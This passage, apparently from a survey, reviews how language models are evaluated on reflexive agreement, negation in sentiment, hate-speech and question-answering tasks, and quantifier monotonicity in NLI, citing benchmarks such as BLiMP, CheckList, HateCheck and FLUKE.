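The model gets both pairs right, but any cut-off that accepts the third sentence also accepts the second, so a cut-off can label at most three of the four sentences correctly. Single judgments are closer to what text classifiers do in practice, because a spam filter or moderation system classifies one text at a time, with no matched text for comparison.

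People may also find it easier to choose between two sentences. Warstadt and colleagues mention this as a possible reason their judges disagreed with published labels more often than the judges in an earlier study that used pairs.

The words in the templates can also inflate pair scores. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argue that a model that knows agreement should be able to inflect any verb, including unlikely ones. They found that the usual pair tests overestimate how systematic language models are by that standard. Models scored up to 40 percent better on verbs to which they assigned a high probability in the context. These pairs test subject-verb agreement, but reflexive tests with a handful of verbs have the same weakness.

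### Recurrent networks and intervening nouns

Marvin and Linzen used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs on subject-verb agreement, reflexives and words like "ever". They tested two recurrent networks that had read 90 million words of Wikipedia. One of them had extra training in labeling each word's grammatical role. For comparison, they included a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting sequences, and people recruited online. These are the percentages of reflexive pairs that each got right:

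| Acceptable sentence | 5-gram | Recurrent network | With grammatical labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators embarrassed themselves | 50 | 83 | 86 | 96 |
| The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself | 50 | 86 | 83 | 91 |
| The manager that the architects like doubted himself | 50 | 55 | 56 | 87 |

The networks handled sentences like the one about the bankers but were close to guessing on those like the one about the manager. A model that always matched the reflexive to the nearest noun would show much the same pattern. It would always get the pilot's reflexive right, and it would get about half of the manager sentences right, those where both nouns have the same number. Guessing on the manager sentences would also get about half right, so we can't tell from the overall score which the networks were doing.

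Marvin and Linzen broke the scores down further for subject-verb agreement, where the intervening noun clearly reduced accuracy. The plain recurrent network chose the right verb 83 percent of the time in sentences like "The author that the minister likes laughs", where both nouns are singular. When the subject was plural and the intervening noun was singular ("The authors that the minister likes laugh"), it was right only 18 percent of the time, far below chance.

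Even on simple reflexive sentences, the network with grammatical labels got only 49 percent on "herself", though it was perfect on "himself" and "themselves". Marvin and Linzen suggest this could be because "herself" is much rarer in text, or because the network had learned a gender bias that makes "herself" unlikely after words like "surgeon". In either case, the network had not learned agreement as a general rule.

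Marvin and Linzen's pairs for words like "ever" show how a minimal pair can go wrong. These words, called negative polarity items, normally need a negative or similar context, so "No students have ever lived here" is fine and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. People chose correctly 98 percent of the time, while the 5-gram model was right on 6 percent of these pairs, far below the roughly 50 percent expected from a model with no relevant knowledge. Marvin and Linzen think the 5-gram model was mostly comparing the openings, and "most students" is presumably more common in text than "no students". The recurrent network scored 40 percent. Its probabilities did favor the correct sentence at the word "ever", but not by enough to make up for the unlikely opening. The scores are hard to interpret, as they acknowledge, because the two sentences differed in word frequency as well as grammar.

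### BLiMP

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to much more of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 categories, with a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. The two sentences in a pair have the same length, at least when counted in entries of that vocabulary. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set. Their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4 percent of the time, and individual people matched it 88.6 percent of the time.

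The models are now history. The recurrent network had read 83 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, had read roughly 8 billion words of web text. A 5-gram model again served as a baseline. These are the percentages of pairs they got right:

| Category | 5-gram | Recurrent network | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement (2 sets) | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
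| Position of the antecedent (7 sets) | 64.4 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Negative polarity items (7 sets) | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers (4 sets) | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| All 67 sets | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 was slightly better than individual people at reflexive agreement and clearly worse in the other categories in the table. The quantifier sets test two restrictions on where quantifiers can occur. "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is acceptable, but "No boy knew at most six guys" is not. "There are few cars" is also acceptable, but "There are all cars" is not. These pairs test whether a model can distinguish well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones, and a model could pass them without being able to draw any conclusion from "few" or "all".

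The scores for single sets are more revealing than the averages:

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5-gram | Recurrent network | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help herself | … himself | 44 | 88 | 99 | 96 |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves | … herself | 58 | 59 | 100 | 86 |
| Carlos said that Lori helped him | … himself | 95 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
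| Mark imagines Erin might admire herself | … himself | 56 | 68 | 73 | 75 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized | It's herself who criticized Karen | 40 | 46 | 37 | 78 |

The pair about the actresses has the same structure as Marvin and Linzen's pair about the manager and the architects, and the recurrent network again did little better than guessing. GPT-2 got every pair right, so some neural language models can handle intervening nouns. We can't tell from this comparison what made the difference, because GPT-2 has a different architecture and was trained on about a hundred times as much text. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues think the amount of text mattered most, partly because four versions of GPT-2 with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters had almost the same overall score.

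The 5-gram model got 95 percent of pairs like the one about Carlos right, but it can do this without applying the clause condition, by giving "him" a higher probability than "himself". The pair about Mark and Erin is a better test of that condition, though it also requires knowing that Mark is usually a man's name and Erin a woman's. People got only 75 percent of such pairs right. On pairs like the one about Karen, GPT-2 got 37 percent right, which is well below chance, so it tended to give the higher probability to the wrong sentence.

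Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues warn against concluding from one good score that a model has learned a rule. GPT-2 got 97 percent right when "that" was correct and "who" was wrong, as in "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad", but only 56 percent when "who" was correct, as in "Nina has learned who most men sound like". A general tendency to favor "that" would explain much of the first score, but it shows up only in the second set.

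They also compared whole-sentence scoring with methods that score only the word where the grammatical difference shows. The methods gave similar results on average across many sets, but could differ on individual categories. In "The cats are numerous", for instance, "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is". A model can therefore give this sentence a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" without giving "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The cats".

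### Passing without grammar

The 5-gram model scored 95 percent on one reflexive set, so simple word patterns may solve other sets too. To test this, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, wrote a rule for every set in BLiMP without using grammatical structure. For pairs like "Carlos said that Lori helped him", their rule chooses the shorter sentence and gets 100 percent. For several of the polarity sets, rejecting the sentence with "ever" is enough. The rules averaged 84.35 percent on BLiMP, above GPT-2's 81.5 percent.

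They also point out that BLiMP's two sets on reflexive agreement contain no misleading nouns, so the reflexive only has to match the one noun before it. GPT-2's 99.6 percent there is therefore less impressive than its 100 percent on the actresses.

The rules show that a model could pass these sets without grammar, not that any model does, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They designed each rule for a particular set while knowing which sentences were correct, and a language model gets no such help. Their reflexive rules were also weaker than the others. The rule for gender agreement, which rejects sentences with "itself", scored only 73.9 percent. On BLiMP as a whole, a single word-sequence model, a 5-gram trained on 3.1 billion words, scored only 61.2 percent. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues take this as a sign that word sequences alone are probably not enough.

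Hand-written sentences are not necessarily safer than generated ones. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a collection of examples from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight carefully matched sentences for each type. But on 2,391 pairs from this collection, a model that counts three-word sequences, with its scores corrected for word frequency and length, did about as well as BabyBERTa, a small neural model for child-directed speech.

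*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) instead takes natural sentences with negative polarity items from existing text collections and removes or replaces the word that makes the item acceptable. For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" becomes "She drinks milk anymore". It has more than 12,000 pairs in 33 languages and covers a wider range of items than BLiMP, whose polarity sets all use "ever".

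On the 212 English pairs, twelve open models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 98.1 and 99.1 percent, or two to four errors each. A 5-gram model got 62.3 percent, so word sequences can't explain most of that success. They do make a difference, since across languages the models had more trouble with pairs that the word-sequence models could not solve.

Natural sentences also cause problems. Reviewers who checked a sample of Güven and colleagues' pairs objected to 30 percent of the English ones because the altered sentence did not have the intended fault. The sample deliberately included pairs that models had got badly wrong. Güven and colleagues then corrected or dropped the faulty pairs.

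In 2019, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues extrapolated from their recurrent network and a related model, and estimated that these two would need well over $10^{20}$ words or word pieces of text to match people on the hardest categories, including polarity items. The open models that Güven and colleagues tested come close to perfect scores in English after training on a tiny fraction of that amount, although on different pairs.

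### Reflexives in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on reflexives asks where the ability comes from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models of the GPT-2 type on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained each model again from scratch on the same text without the sentences that contain reflexives. These are the percentages of 1,000 reflexive pairs from BLiMP that the models got right:

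| Training text | All sentences | Without reflexives |
|---|---|---|
| 68 million tokens | 58.1 | 61.7 |
| 130 million tokens | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| 1.3 billion tokens | 74.7 | 30.5 |
| 5.6 billion tokens | 75.0 | 49.9 |

Removing reflexives from the training text hardly affected the smallest models, which had learned little about them anyway. The larger ones dropped to chance or far below it. Their remaining text still had plenty of sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", in which another pronoun agrees with the subject, but these were evidently not enough. At this scale, then, a model needs to see reflexives in use to learn how they agree. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so the exact figures could change with another random start.

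The same experiment shows that a pair score can depend heavily on how it accounts for sentence length. The models' tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens and leaves the other reflexives whole. Adding up log-probabilities, as BLiMP does, tends to favor the sentence with fewer tokens. When Sindlinger and colleagues divided the sum by the number of tokens, the largest model's score fell from 75.0 to 62.1 percent. They don't regard 62.1 percent as the true score, because dividing by length introduces its own bias.

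None of these works scores a leading model of 2026 on English reflexives. Pair scoring needs the probability of a whole sentence, which companies usually don't provide for their strongest models. GPT-2 had almost no trouble with simple agreement in 2019, so it would be more useful to repeat the sets it failed, such as the one containing "It's herself who Karen criticized".

The clause condition can differ in other languages. The Mandarin reflexive "ziji" can refer to someone outside its own clause, and *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025) examines whether language models handle it as people do, using both natural and constructed sentences. *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?* (2026) tests two Turkish reflexives, "kendi" and "kendisi", with 50 sentences each. Each sentence has two continuations, one in which the reflexive refers to the nearer subject and one in which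 it refers to the subject of the main clause. The model's preferred reading is the one whose continuation it assigns the higher probability. Where a language allows both readings, researchers can judge the model's preference only by comparing it with people's.

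## Negation in sentiment, hate-speech and question-answering systems

Overlooking a "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, which matters for programs that sort reviews, moderate comments or answer questions. A wrong reflexive, by contrast, makes a sentence ungrammatical but usually leaves its meaning clear.

### Cue and scope

To understand a negated sentence, a reader has to identify the negation cue (the word, affix or phrase that expresses negation) and its scope (the part of the sentence whose meaning it affects). In "I do not call customer service often", an example from Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, the cue is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". Because "often" is inside the scope, the speaker may still call occasionally.

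Searching for "not" is not enough to identify negation and its scope, because the cue can be part of a word, as in "unconvincing", and the scope can come before the cue, as in "To Luke ten years in age difference is nothing".

Yanaka and Yamamoto tested two small open models on 1,078 sentences from a collection of reviews. The prompts contained ten solved examples and no instructions. The newer model, Qwen3-4B, identified the negation cue in 64.3 percent of sentences, about the same as a simple baseline (64.7 percent). When the cue was already marked, it copied the scope correctly 76.0 percent of the time but gave the scope's last word correctly only 32.6 percent of the time. A model that can identify the scope should be able to do both. Some of these errors may instead be due to the lack of instructions.

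### Ignoring "not" and overreacting to it

A classifier can go wrong with negation in two opposite ways. It can ignore the cue, so that "not good" counts as praise, or it can treat every cue as a sign of a negative label, whatever the scope. Here is what each mistake does to some invented restaurant reviews:

| Sentence | Correct label | Ignoring "not" | Treating "not" as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
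| The food was not good | negative | positive | negative |
| I had not been there before, but the food was good | positive | positive | negative |
| The food was not bad | positive | negative | negative |

A test of sentences like "The food was not good" catches a classifier that ignores "not", but a classifier that overreacts to "not" gets a perfect score. The sentence about a first visit, where "not" doesn't affect the sentiment, catches only the classifier that overreacts. Both classifiers get "The food was not bad" wrong, so that sentence can't show which mistake a classifier is making.

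Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to NLI in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*. They took existing premise-hypothesis pairs with a negation cue, removed the cue and labeled the new pairs by hand. In one pair, the premise is "My grandfather was not a nice man", and the hypothesis describes him as the nicest guy you'll ever meet. Removing "not" changes the label from contradiction to neutral, so a classifier that ignores "not" must get one version wrong. In another pair, the premise is "The rabbis were not impressed by these signs", and the hypothesis is that the rabbis certainly saw the signs. The premise entails this with or without "not", so a classifier whose answer changes is reacting to the cue itself.

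The multilingual model that Hartmann and colleagues tested often labeled the negated version of an example correctly and the version without negation incorrectly, even when the negation was irrelevant to the label. This suggests that the model overreacts to negation, as one would expect from a model trained on data in which negation words often appear in examples labeled as contradictions.

How much each mistake matters depends on how often negation affects the label. Removing the negation cue changed the correct label in 69.4 percent of the English pairs and in 53.5 to 71.9 percent of the pairs in four other languages. A classifier that ignored negation but was otherwise perfect would get more than two thirds of the negated English pairs wrong. About three quarters of the English entailments and contradictions switched to the opposite label when the cue was removed, while 90 percent of the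 neutral pairs stayed neutral.

Hartmann and colleagues also analyzed a set of pairs that Hossain and colleagues made in 2020 by adding "not" to the main verb of MultiNLI sentences. The negation changed the label in 60.0 percent of those pairs. Neither figure applies to negation in general, because both sets leave out many kinds of sentence. For example, Hartmann and colleagues dropped sentences that needed a complicated rewrite after the negation cue was removed.

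### Sentiment

In 2017, a competition invited some teams to build sentiment classifiers and others to break them with small edits to film reviews. In *Breaking NLP*, Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017) describe the 99 pairs of original and edited sentences that they submitted as breakers. On average, the six classifiers, all now outdated, got exactly one of the two sentences right in 72.6 percent of the pairs. When "a remarkably convincing examination of heroism" became "a remarkably unconvincing examination", four of the six gave the wrong label.

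Some edits fooled none of the classifiers. For example, every classifier gave the intended label, negative, to both "This is one of the worst movies of the year" and "This is not one of the worst movies of the year". Mahler and colleagues point out that a classifier could do this just by spotting the word "worst", and they conclude that it would have been better to leave such pairs out. The negative label is also debatable for the second sentence, which some readers would take as faint praise.

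A collection of tricky sentences finds faults but can't show how common they are. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a more systematic method called CheckList, which borrows from software testing. The tester lists the capabilities that a classifier needs, such as vocabulary or negation, and then writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. For negation, it could include "I didn't enjoy the flight", which is negative.
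- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one place name with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way. For instance, adding a complaint to a review should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

The software generates the test sentences from templates. The tests use only the classifier's answers, so they also work on commercial products whose inner workings are secret. One commercial sentiment classifier failed on 76.4 percent of the sentences in a minimum functionality test of negation.

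The type of test determines which mistakes it can catch. A directional test might add "not" to a favorable review and check that the sentiment doesn't become more positive. A classifier that ignores "not" would pass, because its answer wouldn't change. An invariance test that adds "I had not been there before" to a review would catch a classifier that overreacts to "not", but it would also miss one that ignores the word. In the example Ribeiro and colleagues give, all the negation tests are minimum functionality tests.

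Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models*, use CheckList results to show how little an overall score reveals. These are the percentages that two fine-tuned encoders got right:

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences from film reviews | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Negated praise with neutral words in between | 26.0 | 69.8 |
| A question answered with "no" | 44.6 | 45.2 |
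| An opinion that has changed over time | 81.2 | 89.0 |

A sentence of the second kind might be "I can't say, after a week in the city, that the food was good". BERT's 26.0 percent is what we would expect if it reacts mainly to "good" and overlooks a distant "can't". The two models, both now old, differ by only 2.1 points on ordinary sentences but by 43.8 points here, so a developer choosing between them on overall accuracy would miss how much they differ on negated reviews.

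Sentences built from templates are all alike. Lee and colleagues instead generated tests by adding words to existing labeled sentences. Their tests produced more failures than earlier test suites for 22 of the 25 capabilities they tested in sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. A good score on a template test may therefore partly reflect how narrow the test is.

### Hate speech

A moderation system that overlooks negation can let abuse through or delete posts that defend the people under attack. Of the 29 tests in the *HateCheck* suite (2020), 18 contain different kinds of hateful sentence and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Each harmless sentence differs minimally from a hateful one, as in "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants".

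Two of the tests are about negation. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists their sizes and gives an example of each:

| Sentence | Correct label | Number of sentences | Ignoring negation | Treating negation as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [group] lives do not matter | hateful | 140 | not hateful | hateful |
| No [group] deserves to die | not hateful | 133 | hateful | hateful |

If the other sentences work like these examples, a classifier that ignores negation but is otherwise perfect gets all 273 wrong. One that treats negation as a sign of hate gets the 140 hateful sentences right and the 133 harmless ones wrong. Its overall score of 51 percent looks like guessing, and only separate scores for the two tests (100 and 0 percent) show that it follows a fixed rule.

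The harmless sentences are also difficult for a classifier that relies on single words. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT and RoBERTa use words for groups of people as signs of toxicity, and "No [group] deserves to die" combines such a word with "die". The 173 sentences in *HateCheck* that quote hate speech to condemn it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful", are difficult too. They contain no negation cue, but the classifier must again account for how the rest of the sentence rejects the hateful part.

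*GPT-HateCheck* (2024) keeps both negation tests but uses a language model to write the sentences, which makes them more varied than templated ones. An NLI model then checks them against hypotheses such as "That text contains a negation". This check depends on how well the NLI model handles negation, so it could discard the unusual sentences that would make the test harder.

### Negation compared with other edits

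*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether negation is harder for models than other changes to a sentence. It compares 17 kinds of edit, including spelling mistakes, synonyms, passives, casual style and Singaporean English. GPT-4o made the edits, and people checked them and decided whether the correct answer had changed. Each task had about 100 edited items per kind of edit.

The negation edits use many forms besides "not". "They were afraid of the robots" became "They were not afraid of the robots", "They were seldom afraid of the robots", "They were fearless of the robots" and "They were not unafraid of the robots", among others.

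Otmakhova and colleagues score a model by how often an edit changes whether it is right. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the model is right on original item $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $m_i$ be the same for the edited item. The score, which they call unrobustness, is

$$U = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

A low score is good. The score rises when the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, because in both cases its success depended on the wording.

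They tested three small fine-tuned models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five large language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5). GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest, and the others are history. These are the average scores:

| Task | Negation, fine-tuned models | Negation, large models | All edits, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 22.9 | 16.9 | 5.6 |
| Whether a speaker contradicts earlier dialogue | 33.0 | 28.2 | 7.8 |
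| Whom a pronoun refers to | 24.5 | 24.3 | 11.1 |
| Finding names in a text | 5.5 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| School mathematics | – | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Following instructions | – | 23.2 | 10.5 |

Negation caused more trouble than the average edit in every task except finding names, where it hardly matters. For example, "Madrid is not in France" contains the same two place names as "Madrid is in France". Negation was the hardest edit in four of the six tasks. In the pronoun task, changing active sentences to passive was slightly harder. On sentiment, negation had an average score of 19.1, compared with 2.1 for spelling mistakes.

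The comparison is not quite fair, though. A spelling mistake leaves the correct label unchanged, so a model passes if it repeats its answer. Negation changed the correct label in 53 percent of the sentiment items, 49 percent of the pronoun items and 41 percent of the dialogue items, and a model has to change its answer to pass those.

These percentages also show how a model that ignored negation completely would score. It would give the same answer before and after the edit, so whether it was right would change exactly when the correct label changed. On sentiment, it would score about 53. The large models scored far lower, at 16.9, so they clearly respond to most negations in film reviews. In the dialogue task, their 28.2 is much closer to the 41 that a model ignoring negation would score. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels, since annotators agreed only 79 to 84 percent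 of the time on negated items in these three tasks.

Larger models were not much better at negation. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 scored 22 with 8 billion parameters, 17 with 70 billion and 18 with 405 billion. Over the same range, its score for spelling mistakes fell from 10 to 2. Telling GPT-5 in advance that the text contained an added negation didn't consistently help.

Training a model to reason before it answers may help in some tasks. One mathematics problem has a class of 12 boys and 12 girls, in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team, and asks how many students are not. The answer is 17, but it changes to 7 if the problem is edited to say that those fractions are *not* on the team. On such edits, the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 scored 7 and 9, where lower is better, compared with 15 to 18 for the other large models. But on sentiment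 they scored 16.7 and 17.7, no better than the rest. With about 100 items per test, differences of a few points could be chance.

### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

The most extensive recent results are for question answering. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would correctly answer the second question.

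One study built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test factual knowledge, two test reasoning over invented people and places, and two contain questions about pictures. A program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then discarded 17 percent of the resulting pairs, mostly because "never" had added a reference to time.

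To pass, a model only had to change its answer. Yoon and colleagues counted only the questions that it had answered correctly without negation, so ignorance of the facts can't explain a failure. They also checked whether a changed answer was of the right kind, such as a city for a question about a capital. These are the percentages, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Original question correct | Same answer repeated under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
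|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |

Every model often repeated the answer that the negation had ruled out. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored the answers, including its own, but this is unlikely to have distorted the results much. In a sample of answers from Gemma 3 12B, Luna's ratings of repetition matched the majority of three human judges 98 percent of the time.

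The six open models tended to repeat the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although one might expect a model that is sure of the capital of Spain to find it easy to avoid naming it. The strength of this pattern varied from model to model, and Yoon and colleagues didn't measure it for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

Models also had default answers to negated questions, such as one particular city for questions about capitals. They were more likely to repeat their original answer when it was also the default. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 34.2 percent of these cases, compared with 53.2 percent of the others.

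### How the models arrive at another answer

To find out how this happens, Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They used interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. Here, the two inputs were the same question with and without "not". If the replacement moves the answer toward the other question's answer, the replaced part helped to produce the difference.

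In Gemma 3 12B, the effect of "not" first reaches the words that define the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and then the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The change at that position is similar for very different questions, almost like a general signal that the question is negated. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases.

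This signal has three effects in the model's later layers:

- Some attention heads, the units through which a model draws on earlier words, normally retrieve the original answer. They now give less weight to "Spain", so "Madrid" loses support.
- Other attention heads give more weight to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons raise the scores of particular cities, such as Paris. They tend to favor the same few candidates whatever the original answer was.

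The model weakens the original answer and strengthens a favorite. This usually gives a suitable answer if the weakening is strong enough and the favorite is a different city. Otherwise, the model can still answer "Madrid". It therefore doesn't seem to work out which answer "not" excludes and then choose from the others.

The failures fit this description. In one attention head of Gemma 3 12B, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it repeated its answer. On a set of questions where the model had always repeated its answer, strengthening the effects of negation reduced repetition from 100 to 57.6 percent. Strengthening randomly chosen parts of the model had far less effect. More than half of the failures remained, so the parts involved in negation don't fully explain them.

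The evidence is weaker on why confident models repeat themselves. Yoon and colleagues tested four models and found no support for the natural explanation that attention heads retrieve the original answer more strongly in the cases that fail. In Gemma 3 4B, the difference went in the opposite direction. The general signal also varies between models. Subtracting it at one fixed layer raised the share of original answers from 4.6 to 41.8 percent in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 1.1 to 11.6 percent in Qwen3.5 9B. It made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B, although subtracting it at an earlier layer had some effect.

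### From odd questions to ordinary labels

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", because almost any answer would be correct and none would be useful. Someone who sees the question might reasonably assume a typing error and answer "Madrid", so GPT-5.6 Luna's results don't show that it misreads half of all negated sentences. The instructions for checking the questions explicitly allowed this kind of oddity, as long as the grammar and meaning were clear. Yoon and colleagues contrast the models with people, but they rely on earlier psychological studies and didn't put the same questions to people, so we don't know how often a hurried person would also answer "Madrid".

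The models' ranking is another reason for caution. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, repeated itself slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 5 and much less often than GPT-5.6 Luna, although both of those models answered more of the original questions correctly. The test may partly measure how a model responds to strange questions, not just how well it handles "not".

Yoon and colleagues don't report whether the models could reason before answering. A model that first writes "the capital is Madrid, so I need another city" would probably repeat its answer less often. Their explanation concerns the moment just before the answer begins, so it may not apply to answers given after several lines of reasoning. Training can reduce the problem. After fine-tuning on negated questions from one benchmark, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85.0 percent of the time on the other five, up from 46.9 percent.

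Labeling a text also differs from answering an open question because the possible labels are fixed, so a sentiment classifier doesn't have to come up with an alternative to a ruled-out answer. "The food was not good" doesn't compete with a well-known fact either, as "not the capital of Spain" does with "Madrid". The film reviews in *FLUKE* are a better guide to labeling, and the large models handled most of the negations in them correctly.

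Translation gives more direct evidence that these models detect negation. *"Not" Is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) covers six open models, four of which Yoon and colleagues also tested. The models almost always kept a negated sentence negated when they translated it. Nguyen and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' activations that distinguishes sentences like "We will not finish the chapter tonight" from the same sentences without "not". Adding this pattern while Gemma 3 12B translated an English sentence made the translation negative 99 percent of the time, and subtracting it removed the negation 95 percent of the time. The figures were 94.9 and 91.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which repeated its answers more than any other model in the question test. Llama's trouble with the question about the capital of Spain therefore probably comes less from missing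 "not" than from failing to use it to rule out a familiar answer.

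## Quantifiers such as all, most and fewer than five

The "no" in "No dogs bark" is both a negation cue and a quantifier, a word or phrase that indicates how much of a group has some property. BLiMP's quantifier pairs test only where such words can occur in a sentence. NLI can test whether a classifier correctly identifies what follows from sentences with "all", "most" or "fewer than five".

### Relations between two sets

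Logicians treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets. In "Most dogs bark", the sets are the dogs ($A$) and the things that bark ($B$). The overlap $A \cap B$ contains the dogs that bark, and $A \setminus B$ contains the dogs that don't. Vertical bars stand for the number of members. Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, distinguish eleven types of quantifier, including these:

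| Sentence | Condition | Barking dogs needed out of 10 | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some dogs bark | $A \cap B \neq \emptyset$ | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| All dogs bark | $A \subseteq B$ | 10 | 100 |
| More than five dogs bark | $\lvert A \cap B \rvert > 5$ | at least 6 | at least 6 |
| Most dogs bark | $\lvert A \cap B \rvert > \lvert A \setminus B \rvert$ | at least 6 | at least 51 |
| Few dogs bark | $\lvert A \cap B \rvert < \lvert A \setminus B \rvert$ | at most 4 | at most 49 |

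"More than five" is a count, while "most" and "few" are proportions, so only the latter depend on how many dogs there are.

In everyday use, though, hardly anyone would say "Few dogs bark" if 49 out of 100 did. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, instead define "few" as fewer than some small number that depends on the context. They also note that people can take "some" to mean "some but not all", although the set condition allows all.

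Montero and colleagues showed 240 people and five models pictures of 100 black squares and white circles. Each completed a sentence about the squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", and estimated their proportion. People used "most" most often when they put the proportion at 91 to 100 percent. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, used it most often for estimates somewhere between 51 and 70 percent, depending on the language. The models' choices are closer to the set condition, but the task asked for the best description, not every true one, so someone who prefers "many" for 60 percent may still accept "most" as true.

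### Which conclusions follow

"Every dog barks" means that $A \subseteq B$, where $A$ is the set of dogs and $B$ is the set of things that bark. Poodles are a subset of dogs, so every poodle barks. The things that bark are a subset of the things that make a noise, so every dog makes a noise. The sentence stays true if we replace "dog" with something more specific or "barks" with something more general, so "every" is downward monotone in "dog" and upward monotone in "barks".

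These directions fix the NLI labels. Here is what happens if the hypothesis replaces one word of the premise:

| Premise | "dogs" → "poodles" | "dogs" → "animals" | "bark" → "bark loudly" | "bark" → "make a noise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs bark | entailment | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| Some dogs bark | neutral | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| Fewer than five dogs bark | entailment | neutral | entailment | neutral |
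| Most dogs bark | neutral | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| Exactly five dogs bark | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |

In "most dogs bark", "most" is neither upward nor downward monotone in "dogs". If six out of ten dogs bark and the four that don't are the only poodles, then most dogs bark but no poodle does.

Negation also creates downward positions, and two downward expressions can cancel each other out. "All" puts "workers" in a downward position, but "not all" puts it in an upward one, so "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner".

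The workers who wrote SNLI often produced entailed hypotheses by replacing a specific word with a general one. A classifier that has learned "more general means entailment" gets the whole row for "some" right and the whole row for "fewer than five" wrong. Downward positions are therefore good for testing whether a classifier uses the quantifier.

### FraCaS and MED

*Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) reports that diagnostic test sets have included monotonicity for decades. One of the oldest is FraCaS, from the 1990s. Each FraCaS problem originally consisted of one or more premises, a yes-or-no question and an answer, according to *Computational Semantics and Evaluation Benchmark for Interrogative Sentences via Combinatory Categorial Grammar* (2023). Bill MacCartney later converted the problems to NLI by adding hypotheses.

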